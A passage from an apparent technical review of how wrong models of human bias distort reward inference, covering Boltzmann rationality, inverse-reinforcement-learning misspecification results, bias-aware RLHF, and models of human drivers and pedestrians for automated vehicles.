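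Those models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may predict biased choices better. The agreement with human observers is the more lasting problem. It would help a machine reject the idea that a driver wants to crash, which no observer would take seriously, but it would help much less in telling a driver who likes risk from one who misjudges speed, because observers often get that wrong too.

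## What a wrong model of the person costs

Suppose an observer watches a driver pull out into the small gap from the original junction example. For a careful driver, going is worth −10 there and waiting −4. The observer starts with two equally likely explanations: the driver is careful, or the driver values speed, which makes waiting worth −15. The driver is actually careful but misjudges fast cars, and believes that going is worth −1. An observer who leaves out this bias and uses the Boltzmann model will treat pulling out as evidence that the driver values speed. The size of the resulting error depends on β:

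| The observer's model | Probability that the driver is careful | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (keeps the starting probability) | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.02 |
| Boltzmann, β = 10 | Less than 1 in 10²⁶ | 60 |
| The driver's real bias, β = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability an observer gives to the truth, so lower is better. All three Boltzmann observers end up further from the truth than someone who never watched the driver. At β = 10, the odds against the driver being careful would still be about 22,000 to one even if the driver waited at an identical gap the next day. The observer who knows about the bias hardly changes the starting probability, because both kinds of driver would usually pull out here.

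Chan and colleagues measured this kind of loss for the biases they built into the Bellman update. Their main test used 20 randomly generated tasks, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They calculated the probability of each reward function exactly, so any extra loss came from a wrong model of the person. When the observer assumed a Boltzmann model with β = 10, the result could be worse than making no inference at all. Whether the observer used the right model also mattered far more than which bias the person had. A simulated driving task gave the same result.

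The short-sighted walker on the frozen lake heads for the smaller, nearer reward. An observer who assumes the walker has considered both rewards will wrongly conclude that the distant one can't be worth much more than the near one.

In many of the tests, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still made much better inferences than one who used the Boltzmann model. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also helped. An observer who assumed heavy discounting did better than the Boltzmann observer when the person had a short horizon, and the reverse was also true. These two biases often lead to the same choices, so this doesn't show that any rough model of a bias is good enough.

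### When a bias reveals more than good planning

With enough data, every bias except the distorted rewards had at least one strength at which a correctly informed observer learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan and colleagues had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative. The illusion-of-control formula with an exponent of 0.1 was second, although this setting is closer to the opposite of that illusion, because it makes a step that succeeds 80% of the time seem to succeed only 38% of the time.

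The simulated driver behind a slower car gives a clearer picture of the cause. In this merging task, the driver cared about speed to one of four degrees, and the observer knew how many steps ahead the driver planned:

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged, so the observer learned almost nothing about that driver's preferences. The log loss stayed close to 1.386, which is the loss from guessing among four equally likely possibilities. With a shorter horizon, the manoeuvre depended on how much speed mattered to the driver, so it revealed something about the driver's preferences. The gain at three steps is about what an observer gets from narrowing four possibilities to two. The gain at five steps matches a case where one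 of the four preferences leads to a different manoeuvre from the other three.

Mutual information measures this effect as the average amount by which seeing someone's behaviour reduces uncertainty about their reward function. If a person would behave identically under every possible reward function, the mutual information is zero, and no inference method can extract any information about the reward function from their behaviour.

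For example, suppose someone can repeatedly choose between a coffee and nothing, and the coffee is worth either 1 or 4 points to them. A perfectly rational person takes it every time in both cases. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 0.5 takes it 62% of the time if it is worth 1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 4, so an observer who watches for long enough can tell which value is correct. Chan and colleagues prove that this works for any number of possible values, assuming the observer knows the exact probabilities. In this example, a single choice supplies only about 7% of the information needed.

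Extra information about a reward function is useful only if it changes what a machine should do. If coffee is free, an assistant can bring it without knowing whether it is worth 1 or 4, but if the coffee costs 3, the assistant needs to know which. In the merging task, Chan and colleagues also tried a method that outputs a single best estimate of the reward function. When it learned from the driver with the seven-step horizon, its estimate pointed in a very different direction from the true reward function, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (1 is a perfect match). Yet a car that followed the estimate in the same scene scored 0.856, on a scale where the best trajectory scores 1 and driving straight on at constant speed scores 0. The method started its search from the true reward function, which probably helped.

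Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would work only if the robot had a precise model of their short-sightedness. The researchers have not tested this on real people.

### Whether a small error stays small

No model of human behaviour will be perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a nearly correct model may not give a nearly correct reward function. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an observer tries to infer the person's favourite number. The observer assumes that the person makes Boltzmann choices. The person does, except that when the favourite is close to 0, they hugely overvalue a tiny interval around 1.

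Suppose the interval is a trillionth wide and the person gives it a billion times its normal weight. The person will still choose a number in it less than once in 1,000 choices, so the assumed model is almost exactly right. But an observer who sees only one choice, a 1, will infer that the favourite is close to 1.

Hong and colleagues generalise this to any task with continuous actions and any set of recordings. However small the permitted difference between the assumed and real policies, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible error. They construct this person by placing a narrow bias at exactly the recorded actions, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

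They also prove a reassuring result, which requires two assumptions. One is that the data point to a single reward function. The other concerns how the probability of an action changes as the reward parameters change: its logarithm must follow a curve with a single peak and a curvature of at least c everywhere. Then:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the real and assumed policies

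The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the states the person visits. With plenty of data, the inferred reward explains the behaviour better under the assumed model than the true reward does, and the curvature makes this advantage at least (c ÷ 2) × the squared error. The advantage can't exceed the divergence, because no model can explain behaviour better, on average, than the process that produced it.

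The bound is useful only if behaviour changes noticeably with the reward. When a driver merges the same way under all four preferences, the curvature is close to zero and the bound allows almost any error. Some ordinary tasks also violate the single-peak assumption. In one small grid from Hong and colleagues, going up is the best move if the reward parameter is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

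Hong and colleagues apply the result to people who misjudge the chances of moving between states or who discount too heavily. In both cases, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the mistake, but the constants are very large. For grids like those in their tests, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount of 0.98, the upper limit on the divergence is 1,000 when a person misjudges these chances by a total of 0.01, though the largest possible squared error in the reward was only 9.

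Their test results were more encouraging than these limits. In three grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too heavily. In Lunar Lander, they simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the real policy moved away from the assumed one.

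The researchers trained a behaviour-cloned policy on the combined Lunar Lander games of ten people. They then inferred the landing pad's position from that policy's behaviour, using models that ranged from a near-optimal pilot to the cloned policy itself. The error fell steadily as the assumed model got closer to the cloned policy. This steady decline is the useful result, because the error had to be small at the end of the range, where the two were identical. However, the pad's position was the only unknown number, and the cloned policy may not resemble any individual player.

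### Which errors are tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which wrong models still lead to the right conclusion given unlimited data. An observer who assumes that people behave optimally is guaranteed to reach it only if that assumption is exactly right. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model can be wrong about the person's exact behaviour and still identify the best policies, as long as the person takes the best action most often in every state and takes every other action at least occasionally. A systematic bias breaks this condition when it makes a worse action more common than the best one.

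Knowing the best policy may not be enough, because a machine often has to choose among imperfect options. Suppose someone picks an option worth 10 points 80% of the time, and each of two others, worth 9 and 0 points, 10% of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model will correctly identify the best option but wrongly infer that the other two are equally good. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model ranks all policies correctly only if the observer is wrong about nothing except β.

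An error in β is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred rewards, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

Any error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of moving between states, however small, removes the guarantee. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the effect as a distance between reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two functions rank all policies identically. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can lead to a distance of 0.5, where the two reward functions have almost nothing in common.

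For example, suppose the observer assumes that the person's discount is 0.98 when it is 0.99. Consider a reward function that gives the person 980 points for entering a shop and subtracts 1,000 when they leave one step later. At a discount of 0.98, the two cancel, so the observer cannot rule out this reward function from the person's behaviour. At 0.99, every visit is worth −10, and an assistant that used this reward function with the correct discount would steer the person away from the shop. If the reward and the penalty were both a thousand times larger, a visit would be worth −10,000.

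An algorithm that is biased toward small, simple rewards would be unlikely to infer such a pair. The theorem shows that the data can't exclude a large error, not that one is likely. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, provided the true one remains among them. Hong and colleagues get a proportional limit for the same kind of error partly because they assume the data point to a single reward function, which rules out pairs like the shop's.

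The 2024 paper also criticises their use of squared error. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a huge squared error but leaves all preferences unchanged. If one person values the first of two options 0.01 points more than the second, and another person values it 0.01 points less, the squared error is tiny but their rankings are opposite. At β = 0.5, these two people would choose the first option 50.1% and 49.9% of the time. Partly for this reason, Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees a good inference after a small change in the observed policy.

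Citing earlier work by Freedman and colleagues, Skalse and Abate note that a wrong assumption about which options the person had can also be disastrous. Their longer synthesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the warning about small errors in the discount. It adds that with a correct standard model, the remaining ambiguity about the reward function is harmless if the machine uses that function in the environment where it learned it, but may not be in a new one.

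### Fitting β instead of modelling the bias

A simpler approach is to keep the Boltzmann model and estimate β from the person's behaviour. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated people crossing a grid of coloured squares, where each colour had a different reward. The researchers estimated β from tasks with known rewards, then inferred unknown rewards from five more pieces of feedback. They compared the results with those from a default β of 1 and from a model of the person's actual bias. They measured regret, which is 0 if a machine using the inferred rewards does as well as possible and 1 if it does no better than random behaviour.

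Fitting β reduced regret for people who discounted heavily and for people who attended only to the most intense moment. For people with both biases, average regret fell from 0.37 to 0.11, while a model of their actual biases gave 0.05. Fitting β made little difference for optimists and pessimists. The best β for them changed with the reward function, and no β reproduced their behaviour well when the bias was strongest. Even a good fit did not always help, because when people discounted very heavily, many different rewards fitted their behaviour almost equally well.

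Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a limit on how probable a mistake is under the true reward:

P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β × points lost by the choice)

The driver who pulled out lost 6 points on average, so the limit is exp(−6β), or 0.05 at β = 0.5 and almost zero at β = 10. An observer who sets β too high therefore treats an ordinary mistake as strong evidence against the truth, while one who sets it too low mainly learns more slowly. Ghosal and colleagues' proof that a low β is harmless when the person never makes mistakes leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula and does not hold in general, so the support for guessing low comes mainly from their simulations.

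Skalse and Abate's result that any error in β is tolerable seems to contradict this finding because it assumes unlimited data, a person who follows the Boltzmann model, and rewards that can be scaled up or down to absorb the error. Ghosal and colleagues had only a few pieces of feedback and fixed the overall size of the rewards, so an error in β had to distort the rewards in some other way.

Ghosal and colleagues' results also look more favourable to the Boltzmann model than Chan and colleagues' results, which showed that it could be worse than no inference. Chan and colleagues' fixed β of 10 probably explains part of the difference. When Ghosal and colleagues raised their default from 1 to 5, inference from short-sighted people got worse, and when they lowered it to 0.5, the default performed almost as well as the fitted value. Because β depends on the scale of the rewards, the values in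 the two studies are not directly comparable, but the direction of the effect is clear.

The studies also simulated people differently. Ghosal and colleagues' made Boltzmann choices based on their biased values, whereas most of Chan and colleagues' always took the action that looked best to them. The studies' measures differ too. Log loss grows without limit as an observer becomes more certain of something false, but regret stops growing once the machine is doing as badly as it can. Neither study measured log loss with a fitted β on people with known biases, which would be the direct test.

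Modelling the bias would still help even if the observer fitted β. The driver in the junction example pulls out 82% of the time when waiting is better, so the best-fitting non-negative β at that gap is 0. The observer would then ignore the driver's behaviour and keep the starting probabilities. That avoids a confident mistake but discards what the observer could have learned by modelling the misjudgement.

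Ghosal and colleagues also had seven people demonstrate routes under time pressure with slippery controls and compare pairs of finished routes. A fitted β improved inference from the demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for the comparisons, which people found easy. The improvement was clearest when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). With a realistic β for each kind, it could request comparisons from someone whose demonstrations were unreliable. The study was small, and participants had to be told which rewards to pursue, which is rarely possible in daily life.

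### Lowering β for suspect judgements

Developers of language models use the Boltzmann formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns scores that explain their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The formula normally uses the same β for every comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) proposes lowering β for choices that look biased. For example, people often judge that a woman with a history of activism is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

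A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method then calculates β for that choice:

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (threshold − probability of bias)))

In the larger of two tests, k was 30 and the threshold was 0.4, so β fell from 0.95 for a choice with a 30% probability of bias to 0.05 for one with a 50% probability. A choice with a β near zero has almost no effect on the reward model.

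The larger test covered 29 kinds of bias, and each question had a correct answer and a biased one. Horter and colleagues simulated the human choices and varied how often they favoured the biased answer. The table shows how often a model with 7 billion parameters gave the correct answer after training:

| Correct to biased choices in training | Fixed β of 1 | Adjusted β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
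| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before training, the model was correct 42.4% of the time. With three biased choices for every correct one, other fixed values of β did as badly as a β of 1. The theory predicts this because rescaling the scores can offset a β that is the same for every comparison, and no positive fixed β can give the less popular answer the higher score. Varying β between comparisons can change the outcome, since three biased choices with a β of 0.05 count for less than one correct choice with a β of 0.95.

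The method also has to include an evaluation of the chosen answer, not just the question. In the smaller test, with only 21 test questions, lowering β for every choice on a question likely to trigger bias did not help, but evaluating the chosen answers raised accuracy from 9.9% to 54.6%.

The gain in accuracy depends heavily on how well the judge recognises each kind of bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 kinds that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds where the judge was close to chance. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each kind to check whether the judge was usually wrong about it, and reversed the judge's verdicts if so.

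Each question had only one correct and one biased answer, so a judge that recognised the biased answer could have chosen the correct one itself. Horter and colleagues did not compare their method with training directly on the judge's choices, so the study doesn't show how much the human feedback contributed. Real annotators also compare answers that have no agreed correct choice. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrides what people say they prefer. Someone who chooses a small benefit now over a larger one later may be giving in to temptation or may prefer to have it now, and a judge that marks every such choice as biased would discard the preference in both cases.

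## Why biases are hard to model on the road and beside robots

A car's software has to predict what the driver in the next lane will do from the movements of that driver's vehicle. It has a few seconds to do this, whereas a developer can examine a written preference for as long as necessary.

### What recordings leave out

Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that an automated vehicle cannot directly observe other road users' intentions, goals or planned manoeuvres. It has to infer them from motion, context and traffic rules. Beliefs and attention are just as hidden. A recording of the driver who pulled out at the junction would show when the car moved, but not whether the driver had misjudged the oncoming car's speed or never seen it.

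Driving data can even fail to show when a driver made a decision. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, analysed 1,878 left turns that 16 people made across the path of an oncoming car in a driving simulator. The accelerator pedal showed when a driver decided to go, but nothing in the car's motion marked a decision to wait. Up to 15% of the "go" trials may have included a change of mind, in which the driver accelerated and then stopped short, but the researchers couldn't tell this apart from inching forward while waiting. They considered asking drivers to press a button when they decided to wait, but feared that this unfamiliar action would interfere with the decision.

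The mistakes that matter most are also rare. Suppose a driver overlooks another vehicle in 1 merge out of 1,000. A record of 1,000 merges has a 37% chance of containing no such failure, and the chance only falls to 5% at about 3,000 merges. A model that never predicts the failure would still be right 99.9% of the time, so average accuracy is almost useless for judging how well a model predicts the dangerous case.

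Researchers can stage emergencies instead. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios*, put 58 licensed drivers through three of them in a simulator, without telling them what the other vehicles would do:

| | Another car cuts in | Car ahead brakes hard | Car changes lane near a stationary obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
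| Brake reaction time (seconds) | 1.62 ± 0.33 | 1.42 ± 0.35 | 0.73 ± 0.48 |
| Drivers who braked / steered | 54 / 4 | 9 / 49 | 12 / 46 |
| Crashes | 2 | 18 | 12 |

People reacted differently to the same emergency, and most of them braked in one emergency and steered in another. A model that assigned each driver one fixed reaction, such as braking when startled, would therefore fail. The reaction times also show how little warning a machine gets. Banerjee and colleagues needed about 12 minutes of simulated driving to estimate one driver's attention habits, but during a merge a machine can observe a stranger for only a few seconds.

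### Taking back control

A driver can also change within those few seconds. A semi-automated car sometimes has to hand control back to a driver who was reading or playing a game and who needs time to work out what is happening. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, built a model meant to track this change as it happens.

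They first collected 1,312 takeovers from 41 drivers aged 20 to 35 in a full-size simulator. The car travelled at 100 km/h towards roadworks in the leftmost of four lanes, and the driver had to slow down and move right. The request to take over came 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds in advance. Until then, the driver watched the road, watched a video, read a book or played the number game 2048 on a phone.

The model is a simulated driver who learns by trial and error to make progress without crashing, but has three limits:

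- **Noisy perception:** the driver misjudges the distance to other vehicles, by larger amounts when they are further away.
- **Looming aversion:** objects that approach quickly carry an extra penalty.
- **Delay:** up to two seconds pass between a decision and the movement that carries it out.

The strength of each limit is an input to the trained network, so one network can imitate many different drivers. During a takeover, the program keeps 20 candidate combinations of strengths and weights each by how well it reproduces the last half second of driving, much as Zhu and colleagues' assistant weighted forgetting rates. It also shifts every candidate slightly at random so that the estimate can follow a driver whose state is changing. It then simulates the next three seconds and issues a warning if the simulated driver crashes.

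Sun and colleagues tested the warnings on 200 recorded takeovers that had ended in a collision. They compared the model with a simulated driver who had no limits and with the assumption that every vehicle keeps its speed and direction:

| Warning came at least | Model with limits | Driver without limits | Constant speed and direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 seconds before the crash | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
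| 1 second before | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| 2 seconds before | 58.5% | 0% | 15.0% |

The lead over the other two methods is large, but every test case ended in a crash and the study reports no false-alarm rate. A system that warned constantly would have scored 100% in every row. The 200 cases were about 57% of all the collisions, which implies that roughly 350 of the 1,312 takeovers ended in a collision. Sun and colleagues could have used the other 960 or so to measure how often the model warns for no reason. They used only 200 cases because the calculations took so much computing, which is a concern for a method that has to run in a moving car.

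The comparison also lacks a simulated driver with the same three limits fixed at average strengths. Without one, it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from following the individual driver and how much from including the limits at all.

Eye tracking provided a partial check on the inferred limits. On average, more than 75% of the periods with unusually noisy inferred perception overlapped with unusual eye movements, and about 66% of the periods with strong looming aversion overlapped with rapid eye movements or pupil changes. But any overlap counted as a match, and the definition of unusual eye movements used for perception covered at least 35% of each recording, so many matches would have occurred by chance.

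The model also gives every driver the same basic goals, so it has to attribute all differences between drivers to their limits. A driver who brakes early because they like a wide margin would appear to have strong looming aversion. This may not matter for predicting the next three seconds, but it would matter for choosing how to help. Sun and colleagues suggest that the car could keep control a little longer when a driver's delay is growing, or simplify its displays when the driver's perception is poor. They have not yet tested this help on drivers.

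### When the driver reacts to the car

The roadworks in that experiment stayed where they were, whatever the driver did. A self-driving car, by contrast, changes other people's behaviour by moving. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) builds this effect into the plan. The car chooses the actions that give it the highest reward after the human driver has responded:

car's plan = the actions that maximise R_car(car's actions, human's response)

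human's response = the actions that maximise R_human, given the car's actions

To keep the calculation manageable, each car considers its influence on one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 paper by Sadigh and colleagues for the idea that a car might change its own behaviour to influence people.

Suppose a self-driving car could merge in front of a human driver. If it merges, slowing down is worth −2 to the driver and holding speed is worth −20, because of the danger. For the car, merging is worth 5 if the driver slows and −100 if not, since the car then has to swerve back. Waiting is worth 0. Merging is therefore better than waiting only if the probability that the driver will slow is above 100 ÷ 105, or about 95%.

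A Boltzmann model with β = 0.5 puts that probability at 99.99%, so merging looks worth almost 5 points and the car moves over. But suppose one driver in ten has not noticed the car and keeps going. The true probability is then about 90%, and merging is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5. The car chose the dangerous action because it planned correctly from a wrong assumption about yielding.

Reducing β to 0.12 would give the correct 90% in this merge. In a faster merge, where holding speed is worth −50 to the driver, the model with the same β predicts that only about 1 driver in 320 will fail to slow. But a driver who hasn't noticed the car won't slow there either, so the adjusted model would be most overconfident where a crash would do the most harm.

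Assuming that too few drivers will yield is also a problem, because the car could then wait for a very long time in dense traffic. The car can instead test a driver's reaction before committing itself. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car first probes how fast the driver behind it wants to go. If it just drove along in front, it would treat its own speed as the one the driver wanted. If the driver wants to go fast, the car slows down to block the way, and the driver moves into a gap in the next lane.

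Interpreting the reaction still requires a model of the person. A driver who doesn't respond to the probe may be in no hurry or may not have noticed it. Probing can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planning around how people will respond is making cars more aggressive, and that people, who are not perfectly rational, will react to that.

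Over a longer period, people learn what to expect from machines. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, note that drivers may exploit the caution of automated cars and bully them. Cooke and colleagues describe a pedestrian at a crossing who wonders whether an automated vehicle has detected them and what will happen if they step out anyway. The pedestrian's beliefs about the machine can also be consistently wrong in one direction, and recordings of ordinary traffic contain no examples of such errors. Recordings also can't show how people would have reacted if the car had moved differently.

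### Reasoning about the other driver's reasoning

In the merge above, the driver responded to the car without considering what the car predicted the driver would do. In level-k models, people reason about each other to a limited depth. In Li and colleagues' definition, a level-0 person follows a fixed policy and ignores the other person's choices. A level-1 person chooses the best response to that policy, and a level-k person chooses the best response to a level-(k − 1) person.

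Applied to two human drivers at a merge, the rule gives these choices:

| Level | Merging driver | Driver on the main road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Moves over regardless | Holds speed regardless |
| 1 | Waits, expecting the other to hold speed | Slows, expecting the other to move over |
| 2 | Moves over, expecting the other to slow | Holds speed, expecting the other to wait |

Two level-1 drivers both give way and hesitate, while two level-2 drivers each expect the other to give way, so neither does. Each driver plans well and errs only in assuming that the other reasons less deeply than they do. Level-k reasoning is therefore a planning model with this false belief built in.

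Misjudging a driver's level of reasoning by one reverses the prediction, and a single merge can't reveal the level, because a merging driver moves over at both level 0 and level 2. A level-0 driver, who never considers the other driver, would keep moving over even when the other driver clearly wasn't going to slow. A car would need observations of the same driver in several situations to identify the driver's level.

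Li and colleagues model the driver changing lanes at level 2 and the other driver at level 1. Both choose using the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 1. The model adds rewards for showing one's own intentions and for finding out the other driver's. On recordings of real traffic, the model reduced the error in predicting mandatory lane changes by up to 20% compared with a version without communication. This is evidence that drivers communicate through their movements, but it doesn't show that they reason to level 2 and no further.

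### Accumulating evidence

Some researchers doubt that drivers work out the values of different plans and compare them. Zgonnikov and colleagues propose that a driver gathers noisy evidence for going or waiting and acts once there is enough of it. In their simulator, the driver stopped at a junction and an oncoming car then appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away, with 4, 5 or 6 seconds until it arrived. The evidence changes at this rate:

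rate of change = strength × (time to arrival + w × distance − critical value) + noise

Positive evidence favours going, and negative evidence favours waiting. The weight w sets how strongly the driver is biased towards going in front of more distant cars.

With illustrative values of 0.02 seconds per metre for w and 7 seconds for the critical value, a car 5 seconds and 90 metres away gives 5 + 1.8 = 6.8, so the evidence drifts towards waiting. A faster car 5 seconds and 150 metres away gives 5 + 3 = 8, so the evidence drifts towards going. But time and distance both shrink as the car approaches, and after about 0.6 seconds the faster car's total drops below 7 and the evidence starts to drift towards waiting. Whether the driver goes can therefore depend on whether they decide before then.

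The amount of evidence needed for a decision also falls as the oncoming car gets closer. This explains why drivers who went took longer to start when the car was further away in time, which a simpler version of the model could not explain. If the required evidence stayed constant, drivers would decide quickly when the gap was large, because a large gap provides strong evidence. With a falling requirement, drivers must decide quickly when the gap is short but can keep looking when it is long.

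The researchers fitted the model to eight of the nine combinations of time and distance, then predicted the average behaviour in the ninth, and repeated this for each combination. The predictions stayed close to the data. The worst predictions of response time were for a car 4 seconds and 150 metres away, travelling at 135 km/h. The full model has eight parameters and described one of the 16 drivers poorly.

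The Boltzmann model gives only the chance that a driver will go. This model also predicts when, which a nearby car needs. But it contains no goals. A high critical value could mean that the driver dislikes risk, has plenty of time or underestimates gaps. The model also doesn't explain, as a planner can, why a driver would accept a poor gap when two more cars are coming behind the first.

### Keeping risk below a threshold

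Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, propose that drivers tolerate any situation until it feels too risky. They measure perceived risk with a field that extends along the car's expected path and represents where the driver believes the car might end up:

perceived risk = sum over all points of [ height of the field × cost of whatever is there ]

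height of the field along the path = steepness × (look-ahead distance − distance from the car)²

The look-ahead distance is the car's speed multiplied by a fixed look-ahead time. If that time is 3 seconds, the field reaches 30 metres at 10 metres per second and 60 metres at 20. A parked car 40 metres ahead therefore adds risk only at the higher speed. The field also widens with distance and with the steering angle, because the driver is less certain where the car will go.

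The simulated driver speeds up towards a preferred speed as long as the risk stays below a personal threshold, and slows or steers when the risk exceeds it. Most planning models would keep adjusting towards the best position in the lane, but this one lets the car wander, which is closer to how people drive. This has a practical use in driver assistance, because a system that keeps pulling the steering wheel towards the centre of the lane annoys a driver who is happy to be slightly off it.

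Kolekar and colleagues set the model's parameters using data from one 25-year-old volunteer, who did ten normal drives and ten faster ones. They compared the model with published studies of seven situations, including bends, narrow lanes, parked cars and overtaking. The model changed its speed and position in broadly the same direction as people did. For example, it drove more slowly in tight bends and wandered more in wide lanes.

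This is an impressive range for one mechanism, but matching the direction of an effect is an easy test, because a planner that penalises both delay and collisions would also slow down in a tight bend. The model's failures are more informative. After overtaking, the simulated driver doesn't return fully to its own lane, because the risk there is already low enough. At an intersection it would speed up, because it treats the extra road as extra space. The model responds only to objects that are present, whereas a planner can account for a car that might appear. Kolekar and colleagues suggest adding costs by hand to places such as intersections.

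A fixed formula may also fail to capture perceived risk. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, asked 2,164 people to rate short videos of an automated car on a motorway. They used the ratings to estimate how perceived risk changed during each event, then trained a neural network to predict it from the vehicles' movements. The network relied more on signs of conflict while perceived risk was rising and more on signs of stability while it was falling. If drivers do the same, they might brake at a level of danger that they would accept a few seconds later. However, the participants were rating videos and did not control the car.

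### Joining the mechanisms

Most of these theories explain one part of a decision. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, tested how many such parts a model needs to reproduce five familiar behaviours between drivers and pedestrians:

- Drivers speed up to claim priority.
- Drivers brake harder than necessary to encourage a pedestrian to cross.
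- Pedestrians hesitate in front of a car that is giving way.
- Pedestrians hesitate in front of a car that isn't giving way.
- Pedestrians start to cross before a car that is giving way has stopped.

A model that looked half a second ahead reproduced only two of them, the hesitation in front of a car giving way and the early start. Adding estimates of the other person's intentions did not produce the drivers' signals, but also adding up discounted rewards over a longer future did. The simulated driver then brakes harder because this makes the pedestrian more likely to cross at once, so the driver avoids slowing down even more.

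Modelling a pedestrian's hesitation in front of a car that isn't giving way required noisy perception. Suppose a pedestrian needs 3 seconds to cross and judges that the car will arrive in 3.5, but could be wrong by a second in either direction. If the car takes 4.5 seconds, the pedestrian gains nothing from the extra time. If it takes 2.5, the car may hit them. The two errors are equally likely, but only the second changes the outcome, so the average value of crossing falls and the pedestrian slows down.

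Random error in perception can therefore make behaviour systematically more cautious. When Markkula and colleagues added the noise to the action values instead, the simulated pedestrians became more variable but no more cautious. The Boltzmann model also adds randomness after calculating the values, so it would not reproduce this effect either.

They then compared the surviving versions with 7,200 trials in which 60 people crossed a virtual road. When the approaching car slowed down, some people crossed early and others waited until it had almost stopped. Only versions that combined noisy evidence over time, both to perceive the car and to decide, predicted these two groups. The final test used 32 pairs of people, one driving and one walking, in 1,280 encounters. The model was not fitted to these encounters, but it predicted well how timing and having a zebra crossing affected who went first.

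This model is largely a planner. It estimates the values of actions using rewards, discounting and predictions of the other person's response, and accumulates those values as evidence to determine when to act. Thresholds can be combined with planning in a similar way. In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, drivers follow a plan and make a new one only when the perceived risk passes a personal threshold. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) uses such a risk-based model to explain how two drivers behave as they merge, without assuming that either is rational.

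The main disagreement is about how drivers decide what to do. Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that people might use learned rules of thumb without predicting the future, and that another set of theories might explain their data equally well. The drivers in their model speed up less than real ones to claim priority, and with some settings the driver and pedestrian both stop and stay stopped. The model also covers only one driver and one pedestrian, and they describe modelling road interactions in general as "a formidable challenge".

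### How accurate the model has to be

Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that a model has to be accurate only about the aspects of behaviour that affect whether the interaction succeeds in terms of safety, performance and people's satisfaction. In the merge example, the car should move over only if the probability that the driver will slow is above 95%. A model that estimates this probability at 99.99% still leads to the right action if the true value is 97%, but to the wrong one if it is 90%.

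They give two examples of kitchen robots. For a robot that makes tea with a person, it mattered how quickly the person understood the robot's movements, but a model of the person's arm would have made no difference. For a robot that unloads a dish rack and hands over the dishes, modelling the person's arm movement was essential.

The harm an error can do also depends on the setting. Markkula and Dogar distinguish what people prefer to do from what they are able to do. A household robot that misjudges how people move around each other may push them into doing something they like less, and its designers can try again. A car that makes a similar error may require a person to react faster than any human can.

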